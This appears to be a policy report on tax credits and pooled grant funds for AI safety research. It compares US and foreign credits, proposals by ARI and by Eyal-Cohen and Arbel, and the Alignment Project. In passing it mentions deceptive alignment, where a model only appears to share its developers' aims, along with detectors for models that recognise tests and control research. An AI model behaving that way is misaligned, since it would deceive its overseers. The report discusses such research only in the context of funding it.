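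The regular credit pays 20% of spending above a base amount, which depends mainly on the company's revenue and its ratio of research spending to revenue in earlier years. The base is never less than half of this year's qualified expenses. For a company at that minimum, each extra dollar of qualified expenses raises the base by 50 cents, so $1 million paid to a university earns a credit of $65,000. This calculation doesn't use the three-year average, so a company with a long series of university contracts should work out both versions. But it must use the same version for all its research, so university contracts will rarely determine which one it chooses.

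### Basic research and energy research

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* describes two more credits in Section 41 that a company can claim alongside the regular or simplified one. The first is for basic research by universities and scientific nonprofits. Basic research here means original work to advance scientific knowledge without a specific commercial objective. The company must pay in cash under a written agreement, so computing time or access to a model doesn't count. The research must take place in the United States, and the social sciences are again excluded.

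The credit is 20% of the payment above a threshold. The threshold includes a maintenance-of-effort amount, so a company that has cut its general donations to universities below their early-1980s level, adjusted for inflation, must make up the difference before it earns any credit. Frontier companies founded since then have no such donations to maintain, but their threshold is at least half their basic research payments. On payments of $1 million, the credit is therefore at most $100,000, which is 20% of $500,000.

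The other $500,000 counts as contract research at the usual 65%, which adds $45,500 under the simplified credit and brings the first-year total to $145,500. Only this contract portion reduces later credits, so the company keeps $122,750 after three years, compared with $45,500 from an ordinary contract. The basic research route is better for alignment theory, since the research doesn't have to improve a product. It is a poor fit for the detector, which the company wants for its next model. Calling the detector basic research to get the higher credit would invite a dispute with the IRS.

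The other credit is the most generous for joint work, but it covers only energy research. A company gets a credit for 20% of everything it pays to an energy research consortium, with no threshold and no effect on later years. At least five unrelated parties must fund the consortium, and none may provide more than half the money. ITIF, a US think tank, has recommended extending the credit to all fields, because consortia tend to do more of the exploratory work that has large spillovers. This would make AI safety research eligible, but it would also reward companies for contracts they already had, unless Congress added a base amount.

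### Deductions and donations

A company can also deduct the cost of research from its taxable income. Between 2022 and 2024 it had to spread that deduction over several years, so it paid tax on money it had already spent. In July 2025, a new law added section 174A, *Domestic research or experimental expenditures*, to the Internal Revenue Code. For tax years beginning after 2024, this section again lets a company deduct the full cost in the year it spends the money. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $1 million saves $210,000.

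The immediate deduction under section 174A made domestic research cheaper in the short run, but it gave no advantage to safety work or partnerships. A company gets the same deduction for paying its own engineers to make a model faster. Section 174A doesn't cover foreign research, so a company that hires a British university loses both the immediate deduction and the credit.

With the contract, the company in the example saves $210,000 through the deduction and $71,890 through the reduced credit, a total of $281,890 in the first year. A donation of the same size saves at most $210,000, because a donor has no right to the results and so earns no ordinary research credit. Since 2026, US corporations have been able to deduct only the part of their donations that exceeds 1% of taxable income, up to a limit of 10%. A company with $2 billion of taxable income whose donations total less than $20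 million therefore saves no tax on them.

Tax law therefore favours a contract over a donation, although a donation leaves the university freer to choose its questions and with no obligation to the company. A basic research agreement is a reasonable compromise. The company earns a credit without tying the work to a product, and the parties can agree that the university is free to choose its questions and publish its results.

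### Schemes in other countries

France has a tax credit specifically for work with research institutions, the *crédit d'impôt collaboration de recherche* (CICo). It pays large companies 40% of what an approved institution charges them, and smaller companies 50%, on up to €6 million of charges a year. France extended the credit in its 2026 finance law, RegFollower reported, and it now runs until 31 December 2028, according to *CICo 2026*, a guide by the consultancy GAC.

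Japan's open innovation credit has a higher rate for work with universities and national laboratories than for work with other partners. The UK's merged scheme, which replaced two older ones for accounting periods from April 2024, has no higher rate for these partners.

| Scheme | Rate for university work | Credit on a payment of 1 million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US simplified credit | 14% of 65% | $91,000, falling to $45,500 after three years | Permanent |
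| France, CICo | 40%, or 50% for smaller companies | €400,000 or €500,000 | In force until the end of 2028 |
| Japan, open innovation credit | 30% under the 2023 rules; 20–25% for most company partners | ¥300,000, within a cap tied to the company's tax bill | No fixed end date under the 2023 rules |
| UK merged scheme | 20% of 65% | £130,000, or £97,500 after 25% corporation tax | In force since April 2024 |

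Japan revises its research credits often, so a company there should check the rate for its own tax year. The table leaves out each country's ordinary deductions, so it compares credits, not total tax savings.

ITIF listed the UK, France and Japan among countries with more generous incentives for joint research than the US, but the UK's merged scheme is generous to all research, not especially to joint research. Like the US credit, it counts all of a company researcher's salary but only 65% of a university contract. It is worth more than the simplified US credit, partly because spending this year does not reduce a company's relief next year, whereas under the US credit it does.

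The French scheme also sets conditions on the partnership. The partners must sign their contract before the work begins, the institution must bear at least 10% of the cost, and it must be free to publish its own results. The company may not take all the results. A government that wanted independent safety research could copy these conditions even with a much lower credit rate. At 40%, it would spend a great deal subsidizing contracts that companies would have signed anyway.

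### How companies respond

The best evidence on contracted research comes from Canada. In 2004 it changed its research tax credit so that more small private companies could claim 35%, instead of 20%, on more of their spending. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020), in *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, compared changes in research spending at companies that gained from the new rules and companies that did not. Total research spending rose by 17% among the eligible companies. Spending on contracted research was more sensitive to its cost than spending on researchers' wages.

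This result is encouraging for joint work, and it makes sense because a company can sign or end a contract more easily than it can hire or dismiss a research team. But the result covers all contracted research, not just work at universities, and the Canadian credit was far larger than the few cents per dollar a US company gets.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Tax Credits Affect R&D Expenditures by Small Firms?* (2014), estimated the increase at 15% and the elasticity at about −1.5, meaning a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research raises research spending by about 1.5%. As a rough illustration, if the $45,500 left from a university contract counts as a 4.55% price cut, a company that would have spent $10 million at universities would spend about $10.68 million, and the credit would cost the government about $490,000. That is around $1.40 of new research per public dollar. With an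 elasticity of −0.2, the same credit would buy about 20 cents of new research per dollar.

In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) studied a 2008 change that gave more UK companies the generous tax relief for small and medium-sized firms. The government doubled the limit on a qualifying company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. The researchers compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. Apart from the relief, the two groups should be almost identical, provided companies had not adjusted their assets to get under the limit. The researchers found no sign that they had.

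The relief raised research spending and patenting for up to seven years. A 1% fall in the cost of research increased patenting by at least 2%, at the usual level of statistical confidence. Patents are useful evidence because a company can relabel ordinary spending as research to claim more relief, but it cannot get a patent that way. The relief also had spillovers, as other companies working on similar technologies innovated more. An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 for research spending and calculated that UK business research would have been around 10% lower in 2006–2011 without the relief.

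These results are stronger than Taylor's doubts about credits would suggest, but they come from smaller companies. In the UK, the large effects came from companies that were short of money. In Canada, the response was larger among companies that received the credit in cash because they owed no tax. ITIF (2020) made the same point about cash flow when it welcomed the Canadian study, and noted that large companies do most private research. Neither study provides much evidence about a frontier company with plenty of cash, for which an elasticity well below 1 seems more likely. A small company that builds safety tools is more like the companies that responded.

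The US credit is hardest to use for companies without profits, because they have no income tax to reduce. A company with gross receipts under $5 million, and none from before the last five tax years, can instead apply up to $500,000 of the credit a year against its payroll taxes, in at most five years. If it had no qualified research expenses in any one of the previous three years, the simplified credit is 6% of this year's expenses. Only 65% of a payment to a university counts, so paying one $1 million yields a credit of only $39,000. Nonprofits cannot use the payroll option.

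## Designing a tax credit for AI safety research

The existing US research credit repays a company a few cents per dollar spent on a university contract, whether the contract is for safety research or for making the company's models faster. A credit written for AI safety research could have a higher rate and its own conditions. Its drafters must decide what counts as safety research, how much of the cost to repay, which spending qualifies, who may claim the credit, what claimants must do in return and who checks the claims.

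### Two US proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a 25% credit in March 2025. Its memo to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, lists eight research areas: security, alignment, transparency (including interpretability), safety (robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. A company that claims the credit must:

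- spend more on these areas than it did the year before, a rule known as maintenance of effort
- publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them
- keep a public safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and manages the risks of its models

The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. ARI chose that period to give companies time to plan and to make Congress review the results. ARI's explanation of the plan, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, limits the credit to developers of frontier models.

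The second proposal comes from *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article by law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety research. The abstract of an earlier draft, included in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also listed escalating tax penalties as a separate element, but the published abstract no longer lists them separately.

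The customer incentive would probably cost the most. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives the example of a 10% credit on what a business pays for a certified AI service. If customers accounting for half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost about $815 million over those six months on that company's sales alone. The credit might encourage developers to seek certification, and Arbel argues that it would also influence foreign companies that want American customers. But it rewards sales of finished products, so any effect on research is indirect. Arbel's certificate would also cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, but there is no agreed test for this.

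### What happened in Congress

Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would press Republicans to put its proposed credit into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. It restored the immediate deduction for all domestic research but created no credit for AI safety research. By the summer, ARI was campaigning against another part of the bill, a moratorium on state AI laws, and had helped to organise more than 130 advocacy groups against it. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

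The AI safety bills that attracted attention in 2026 would regulate AI rather than offer tax credits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills that would require audits, require companies to be able to shut down their systems, or ban superintelligence. Two members of the House proposed an AI tax credit, but for training workers. According to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, the credit would repay 30% of training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

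Axios and Arbel both argued that Republicans would accept a financial incentive more readily than new regulation. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because members of both parties sponsor bills that would regulate frontier companies, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some Republicans also oppose targeted credits. The chairman's chapter on innovation in the Joint Economic Committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026) is founded on the principle that tax law should "broaden the base and lower the rate", which leaves little room for a credit for one kind of research.

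### What a 25% credit is worth

Haykel illustrates ARI's plan with a fictional developer, Matrix, which has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. At a rate of 25%, this spending yields $10 million, which Haykel calls a credit but then describes as tax-free income. Making $10 million of income tax-free would save Matrix much less than a $10 million credit.

At the federal rate of 21%, Matrix would owe $210 million without the incentive. A true credit would cut that by $10 million, to $200 million. Exempting $10 million of income would save only 21% of $10 million, or $2.1 million, and reduce the tax to $207.9 million. The exemption is therefore equivalent to a credit of 5.25%. ARI's memo refers only to a credit, so ARI probably intends the larger tax cut, but legislation would have to specify this.

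The rate determines which projects the credit can rescue. In the terms used earlier, where *b* is a project's benefit to the company and *c* its cost, a company with a credit at rate *t* goes ahead if

*b* > (1 − *t*) × *c*

A 25% credit makes a difference to projects that return between 75 and 100 cents per dollar to the company. At 5.25%, the range shrinks to between about 95 and 100 cents. The earlier example, a $10 million project worth $6 million to the company and $20 million to everyone else, would need a rate above 40%, so ARI's credit would not make it profitable for the company despite its large spillovers.

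A higher rate would reach more such projects, but the government would pay more for research that companies had already planned. Suppose a company has $30 million of projects that it would fund anyway and $5 million that it would fund only with a 25% credit. The government would pay $8.75 million for $5 million of new research. If a 40% rate added another $5 million of projects, the government would pay $16 million for $10 million of new research. Each extra dollar of research at the higher rate would cost the government $1.45, which could still be good value if the spillovers were as large as in the example.

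ARI's 25% rate is well above that of the existing research credit, which SIEPR's *Bad breaks* puts between 11.1% and 15.8% of spending over the benchmark. ARI wants its credit to complement existing incentives but does not say whether a company could claim both for the same dollar. If it could, $1 million of wages might earn $250,000 from the new credit and $110,600 from the simplified credit in the first year, on top of the $210,000 saved through the ordinary deduction, so the company would pay about 43 cents per dollar of wages. If it had to choose, the new credit would be worth about 14 cents more per dollar than the simplified credit.

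### Which spending earns the credit

ARI requires a company to spend more than it did the year before. Haykel writes that this makes the credit reward new research instead of subsidising existing work. But in the Matrix example, the 25% applies to all $40 million. If Matrix spent $39 million last year, it would meet the condition with $1 million of new research and receive $10 million. It would receive $250,000 if the credit applied only to the increase.

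| Rule | Credit for Matrix | Public cost per $1 of increased spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all spending, if it has risen | $10,000,000 | $10.00 |
| 25% of spending above half the average of the last three years (here $38 million) | $5,250,000 | $5.25 |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $250,000 | $0.25 |

The middle row follows the pattern of the simplified US credit. The last rule looks by far the cheapest, but every rule has a weakness that the table does not show.

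If the credit applies to the whole sum, Matrix gets nothing for spending exactly $39 million and $9.75 million for spending one dollar more. This gives a company below the threshold a strong reason to spend more. If Matrix had planned to spend only $30 million, it could add a little over $9 million of research and collect about $9.75 million, more than the added research cost. The government would get roughly a dollar of additional research for each dollar it paid. A company that is growing anyway would pass its threshold and collect the credit without changing its plans.

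A credit on the increase in research spending gives a company little reason to do more research in any one year, because each year's spending becomes the next year's baseline. If Matrix is growing and adds a single $1 million study, it earns $250,000 now and loses $250,000 next year. Its only gain is having the money a year early, which at 5% interest is worth about $11,900, or just over one cent per dollar of research. A permanent increase of $1 million a year would earn $250,000 once.

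A company could also profit from moving its spending between years. If Matrix spends $40 million every year, its spending never exceeds the previous year's, and it earns no credit under either of ARI's possible rules. If it spends $80 million one year and nothing the next, it earns a $20 million credit every second year for the same amount of research. Many companies could shift spending this way by choosing when to pay for a computing contract, though few would dismiss a research team to do it.

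A fixed baseline would solve the first of these problems. Congress could set it at each company's average safety spending before anyone proposed the credit, adjust it for inflation, and pay 25% of any spending above it. An extra dollar of research in any year would then earn the full 25 cents. To stop companies from bunching their spending, the IRS could compare totals over four years. But a fixed baseline soon becomes too low for a company that grows quickly. If Matrix's safety spending would have doubled to $78 million without the credit, the company would collect $9.75 million for no additional research.

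Another option is to measure safety spending as a share of all research and development. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million on safety last year out of $780 million in total, or 5%. If its total doubles, its baseline for safety doubles too, so it earns a credit only on safety spending above $78 million. The credit then rewards a shift towards safety and ignores growth, which is closer to the aim of both proposals. It also makes capability research slightly more expensive, because each additional dollar of it raises the baseline by five cents and lowers the credit by 1.25 cents. However, the IRS would have to check two figures, and a company could gain by overstating its safety spending or understating the rest.

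### What counts as safety research

ARI's eight areas go well beyond the technical research that most people in the field would call AI safety. Various laws already require companies to protect personal data, and research on how people work with AI could include designing an ordinary chatbot screen. ARI's definition of governance research includes developing oversight frameworks and risk management practices. Unless Congress excluded this work, a company might claim 25% of the cost of writing the framework it needs to qualify for the credit.

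A narrow list would prevent much of this but would soon be out of date. The engineering fields behind AI safety keep changing, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, and many experts doubt that refinements of today's methods will be enough for more capable systems. A list from 2025 would probably favour those refinements, which companies have the strongest reasons to fund on their own. Congress could instead write a general definition into the law and let NIST publish and revise a list of examples.

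Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities, so a developer may appear to make progress on safety just by building a stronger model. The law could define safety research as work meant to make a model safer than an equally capable one. The test-recognition detector would qualify, because it finds a fault without improving the model's other work. Training a model to follow instructions better would be a hard case, and the law could count half of its cost toward the credit.

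The definition also has to cover computing power, which the existing credit counts only if the company rents it. Safety experiments on frontier models use a lot of it, so leaving out a company's own chips would exclude much of the work. The law should value the use of those chips at the company's cost rather than the price a customer would pay. If an experiment costs the company $4 million in electricity and wear but would cost a customer $10 million, the 25% credit is worth $1 million based on the company's cost and $2.5 million based on the customer's price.

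### Relabelling

Even with a good definition, companies may describe ordinary work as safety research to earn the credit. Suppose Matrix tests every new product and has always recorded this as quality control. If it moves $2 million of that testing into its safety accounts, its reported safety spending rises from $39 million to $41 million. A 25% credit would then pay Matrix $500,000 if it covered only the increase, or $10.25 million if it covered all safety spending. Matrix has done no new research in either case, so limiting the credit to increases does not stop companies from earning it by relabeling existing work.

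Evidence from China suggests that relabelling other expenses as research is a real danger. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a scheme that lowers a company's tax rate once its research spending passes a set share of its sales. Like ARI's rule, the scheme gives a large benefit only to companies that pass a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending, though companies also did more real research. The estimate covers all kinds of research, and safety work is harder to distinguish from other AI research than research is from office expenses.

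Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection to subsidies, but replies that *Racing to Safety* includes attestation and audit mechanisms designed for this problem. Arbel also argues that companies already invest as much in capabilities as they want to, so it would be irrational for them to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since being caught would damage their reputation.

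The second reply eases the fear that companies would use the credit to build more powerful models. It does much less to address relabelling, because Matrix only has to enter the same tests under a different heading, and looking for such opportunities is part of its tax advisers' job. The subsidy's modest size also weakens Arbel's own case, since a subsidy too small to be worth cheating for may also be too small to change what a company studies.

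According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the 2025 draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that nobody can yet measure safety investment precisely, but argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify and refine them later. This is reasonable for wages, since an auditor can check who worked on a project and for how long, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the project was about safety.

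Drafters could make relabelling less profitable by requiring a company to calculate its spending in earlier years under the same definition. If Matrix wanted to count product testing this year, it would have to add last year's testing to its baseline, and the apparent increase would disappear. The existing research credit has a similar consistency rule. Congress could also exclude work that a law or a customer contract already requires. Neither rule would stop a company from describing new capability work as safety research, so someone with technical knowledge would still have to read the project description.

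### The orphan drug credit as a precedent

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel take as their model the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases so rare that companies see little profit in them. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 introduced a credit for testing these drugs on patients, and hundreds have been approved since. Arbel argues that drug companies had plenty of money before the act, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He expects a safety credit to do the same at AI companies. He says OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing power to a safety team and later left it with 1% to 2%, which he cites as evidence of a similar problem.

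Frontier companies don't lack cash, and a tax credit changes their decision only if the choice was already close. Suppose a research director can use a cluster of chips for either a safety project worth $8 million to the company or a capability project worth $12 million, and each costs $10 million. A 25% credit adds $2.5 million to the value of the safety project, raising it to $10.5 million, and the director still chooses the capability project. If the capability project were worth $10 million, the credit would lead the director to choose the safety project.

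The number of approved drugs is weak evidence that the credit worked, because the same act also gave the maker of an orphan drug seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease. A company might develop a drug for that reason alone, and the total doesn't show how much each incentive contributed. AI safety research has no such protection, and ARI's publication duty gives rivals access to the results. Arbel acknowledges that tax incentives do not fully solve this problem and suggests adding patents with compulsory licensing on fair terms.

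Drug companies also have a clear goal, which is to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, whereas no agency can certify that an interpretability project succeeded. The drafters of a safety credit can still copy two details from the orphan drug credit in section 45C of the Internal Revenue Code. First, a company can claim only for testing done after the FDA has designated the drug as one for a rare disease, so a specialist agency decides what qualifies before the money is spent. Second, the credit counts the full price of testing by outside contractors, while the ordinary research credit counts 65%.

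### Sending money to universities and nonprofits

Neither a credit on all spending nor a credit on the increase gives a company any reason to involve a university, because Matrix can earn the whole amount with its own staff. ARI's publication duty would give outsiders findings to read, but no salaries, computing power or access to models. The nonprofits that do safety research could not claim the credit, because ARI reserves it for frontier developers and because an organisation that owes no income tax has no tax bill to reduce.

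Under Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal, according to Narotzki, money taken back from unsafe developers would pay for independent research and safety benchmarks. But a university could not plan around this money, because it would arrive only after a failure and, probably, a long dispute with the company responsible.

One remedy is a higher rate for outside research. Suppose the credit paid 25% for work by a company's own staff and 40% for work by a university or independent nonprofit. A $1 million study would cost the company $750,000 in-house and $600,000 at a university. The university could charge up to $1.25 million before it cost the company more than in-house work. If Congress copied the existing credit's rule of counting only 65% of spending on outside research, the credit for the university study would be 16.25%, and the study would cost the company $837,500. The university would then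 have to charge over 10% less to match the in-house cost.

The higher rate would need protection against circular payments. A company could set up a friendly nonprofit, pay it for the research and have it hire the company's own engineers. The law could exclude organisations that the company controls, as well as any contract money that returns to the company. It should also value model access at no more than the cost of providing it, so that a company can't claim a large credit for something that costs it almost nothing.

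A blunter remedy is to require a minimum share of the claimed research to take place outside the company. If the minimum were 20%, the fictional company Matrix would have to send $8 million of its $40 million to universities and nonprofits, which is more than a fifth of the Alignment Project's budget. If the rule applied only to the $1 million increase, Matrix would have to send only $200,000. A minimum share would be more reliable than a higher rate, but some companies might satisfy it with contracts nobody needed.

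Refundable or transferable credits would help organisations that owe no tax. Haykel suggests both for developers that operate at a loss, which could then take the money in cash or sell the credit to a company that owes tax. If the law let independent nonprofits claim too, one that spent $4 million of its own money on safety research could receive $1 million in cash, or perhaps $900,000 by selling the credit at a discount. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set a precedent by allowing tax-exempt organisations to claim some clean-energy credits as payments. Cash credits attract false claims, so they make advance checks more important. The law would also have to exclude research that a public grant had already paid for.

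A shared-results condition could help outsiders without sending them money. For example, a company might have to publish the code and data for a new test along with the paper, so that a university could run the test on other models. Matrix might accept this for a $10 million credit, but it would have little reason to share the results of $40 million of research for $250,000. Strict conditions would therefore discourage companies from claiming a credit on the increase in spending, unless the conditions apply only to the research that earns the credit or the rate is much higher.

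### Safety frameworks and recapture

ARI would also require each claimant to publish a safety framework. The memo lists seven elements, including security protocols, incident response and human oversight. Haykel's version adds a more demanding requirement that the company state what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. But because the company writes these statements itself, it could comply by committing to stop training or only to hold a meeting.

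A company can keep a public safety framework while substantially changing its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a public framework before and after the change, so it could probably have met ARI's condition in both years. It still delayed its next model later for safety reasons, which suggests that a framework's text is a poor guide to whether a company will delay or proceed.

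Companies' safety frameworks can be vague about research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that it supports academic work on alignment through research awards and centres at universities, but the passage gives no amounts. A tax credit could require a company to report how much it spent on safety, how much went to outside researchers and what those researchers published. An auditor can check these details more easily than a promise about future conduct.

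Requiring companies to have a safety framework to claim the credit may soon be redundant. Both parties support bills that would make these frameworks compulsory for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If one passes, the credit would reward companies for obeying the law, and Congress should ask for something else in return. A condition that only some developers meet also carries a risk, because in Jensen and colleagues' racing model, subsidizing a slightly more careful developer can lower safety overall.

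Recapture is meant to influence conduct more directly. In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, a company would have to repay its tax benefits if its AI systems caused a significant safety failure, and could also face surcharges. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel base the penalties on the Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes others. Recapture alone does this poorly, because the repayment depends on the credits a company has claimed, not on the harm it caused. Matrix would repay at most $10 million for a disaster that cost billions, and a rival that had never claimed the credit would repay nothing.

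Repaying $10 million would have little effect on a company the size of Anthropic. The threat of repayment might even give companies another reason to hide failures, so the law could waive it for those that report an incident promptly. Fines and audits don't need public money and can apply to companies whether or not they took a subsidy. Tsoy found that they also raise safety investment but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense.

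In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the costs that AI companies can shift to others, but argue that taxes on AI should do more than correct such harms. A tax could also raise money for public research. A small regular levy on frontier developers would do this more dependably than recapture, because it would bring in money even in years without accidents.

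### Who checks the claims

Both proposals rely on the IRS. ARI's proposal would let the Treasury and the IRS consult NIST, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies on definitions and eligibility. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), would build on the IRS's experience with research claims and require companies to document their safety work in detail. The IRS can check whether a company paid a researcher, but Narotzki says Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede that it may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and might need retraining or outside help.

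CAISI is the obvious source of that help because it already tests frontier models. However, Congress has never authorised it, so a new administration could close it or change its work. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would put it into law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI also depends on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. Companies might share less if the staff who test their models could also cost them a tax credit, so a separate group should review claims for the credit.

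The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent private organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN. If it passed, the same organisations could also review claims for the research credit. The law would have to stop companies from choosing and paying their own reviewers, who would otherwise have a reason to be lenient.

The best model seems to be the orphan drug credit, which divides the work between technical reviewers and the IRS. The reviewers would approve a project before it began, based on a short description of the question, the methods and what the company would publish. The IRS would then check only the costs. Prior approval would be impractical for the general research credit, which has thousands of claimants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Opening the credit to start-ups and nonprofits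 would bring many more applications, though the government could limit the work by requiring approval only above a certain amount, such as $500,000. The reviewers would make many of the same judgments as a grant committee, so a safety credit with reliable checks would lose much of the administrative simplicity that makes tax credits attractive.

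## Running a grant fund with several funders

In a pooled fund, several funders pay for one grant programme with a single selection process. Applicants write one proposal instead of one for each funder, and a small funder gets expert reviewers it could not afford on its own. In return, each funder gives up some control over what its money pays for. The UK's Alignment Project and an earlier US programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, both worked this way, but they divided the decisions differently.

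### What the funders agree on

The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it had ten backers: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA), Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Six more had joined by February 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports an additional £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

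Backers of the Alignment Project could contribute money for grants, computing credits or venture capital for start-ups. This let a ministry, a cloud company and an investor join the same scheme, but it makes the total hard to interpret. At the launch, the government announced up to £5 million in Amazon credits but did not make clear whether the £15 million included them. In February, the UK AI Security Institute called the £27 million "available". In August 2026, its web page *The Alignment Project* described the whole sum as "awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

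If 60 grants used up the £27 million, the average grant was £450,000. If £5 million of the total was computing credits, the average cash amount was about £367,000. It was lower still if the fund held back some money in February or invested some in start-ups. The official range was £50,000 to £1 million, with larger grants possible.

The launch and February announcements give amounts for only two backers, Amazon (in credits) and OpenAI (£5.6 million). Outsiders cannot tell from these how much taxpayers contributed, so it is hard to judge whether public money attracted private money or the reverse. A new fund could avoid this by publishing how much each funder gave and in what form.

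The funders also have to agree on a subject. The Alignment Project focuses on two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* breaks these questions down by discipline. Some funders may still score applications in their own way, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants.

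Extra scoring can eliminate many good proposals if it amounts to a veto. Suppose each of ten funders would accept 80% of good proposals, independently of the others. Only about 11% of good proposals would pass if all ten funders had to approve (0.8¹⁰), compared with nearly all if one approval were enough. Real funders agree more often than this, so the difference would be smaller. Still, a large coalition should settle its disagreements when it writes the research agenda, and then let one board choose the projects.

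### Common and separate pots

Funders can share a selection process without pooling their money. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that CIFAR's research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute was paying for four Canadian projects chosen as part of the Alignment Project. Two of them, at Amii, each get $165,000 for a year, with the option of a second. CIFAR can show its own government that Canadian money supports Canadian researchers, and it can use UK AISI's process to compare them with researchers in other countries.

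Separate pots can leave good projects without money, however. Suppose two countries each contribute £2 million, every project costs £500,000, and six of the eight best proposals come from the first country. A common pot would fund all eight. With separate pots, the first country can pay for only four of its six, while the second pays for its two and has £1 million left over, which it must keep or spend on weaker proposals. The countries could reduce this loss by putting, say, a quarter of their money into a common pot for the best remaining projects.

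ARIA backs the Alignment Project but also runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its teams include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. A single funder with a technical plan can commission complementary projects without negotiating the plan with 15 others. But if the plan is wrong, most of the projects may lose their value at once. A pooled fund with a broad call spreads that risk, but nobody makes sure that its projects form a useful whole.

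### Who decides and who pays

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and NSF made all the award decisions. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), allowed Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures to observe the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but gave them no vote. It also barred their employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

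A donor that accepts these terms may end up funding different projects from those it would have chosen. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. NSF announced the first 11 awards on 31 October 2023, and most were for work on robots, vehicles, power systems and other autonomous machines. Only two seem to be mainly about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A donor worried about frontier models would probably have picked more projects that studied them directly, though methods for keeping a self-driving car safe may also prove useful for those models.

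In the Alignment Project, UK AISI leads the programme and runs the selection, but the funding agreement is between the grantee's institution and the "funder(s)", so the money can come from more than one account. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the company's $7.5 million contribution (about £5.6 million). This leaves UK AISI's researchers with less paperwork, but the partners need to agree who checks reports, who approves payments and whom a grantee should call when a payment is late.

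OpenAI also stated that its money did not influence selection and only allowed the fund to support more of the projects it had already vetted. At the average of £450,000 per project, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Before the new funders joined, Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, wrote that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications, found about 100 of them very promising and was £13–17 million short. OpenAI therefore had no part in choosing those 100, though a late funder could still affect which of them get its money. A fund can prevent this by fixing its ranking before it accepts new contributions.

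| | Alignment Project, first round | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round |
|---|---|---|
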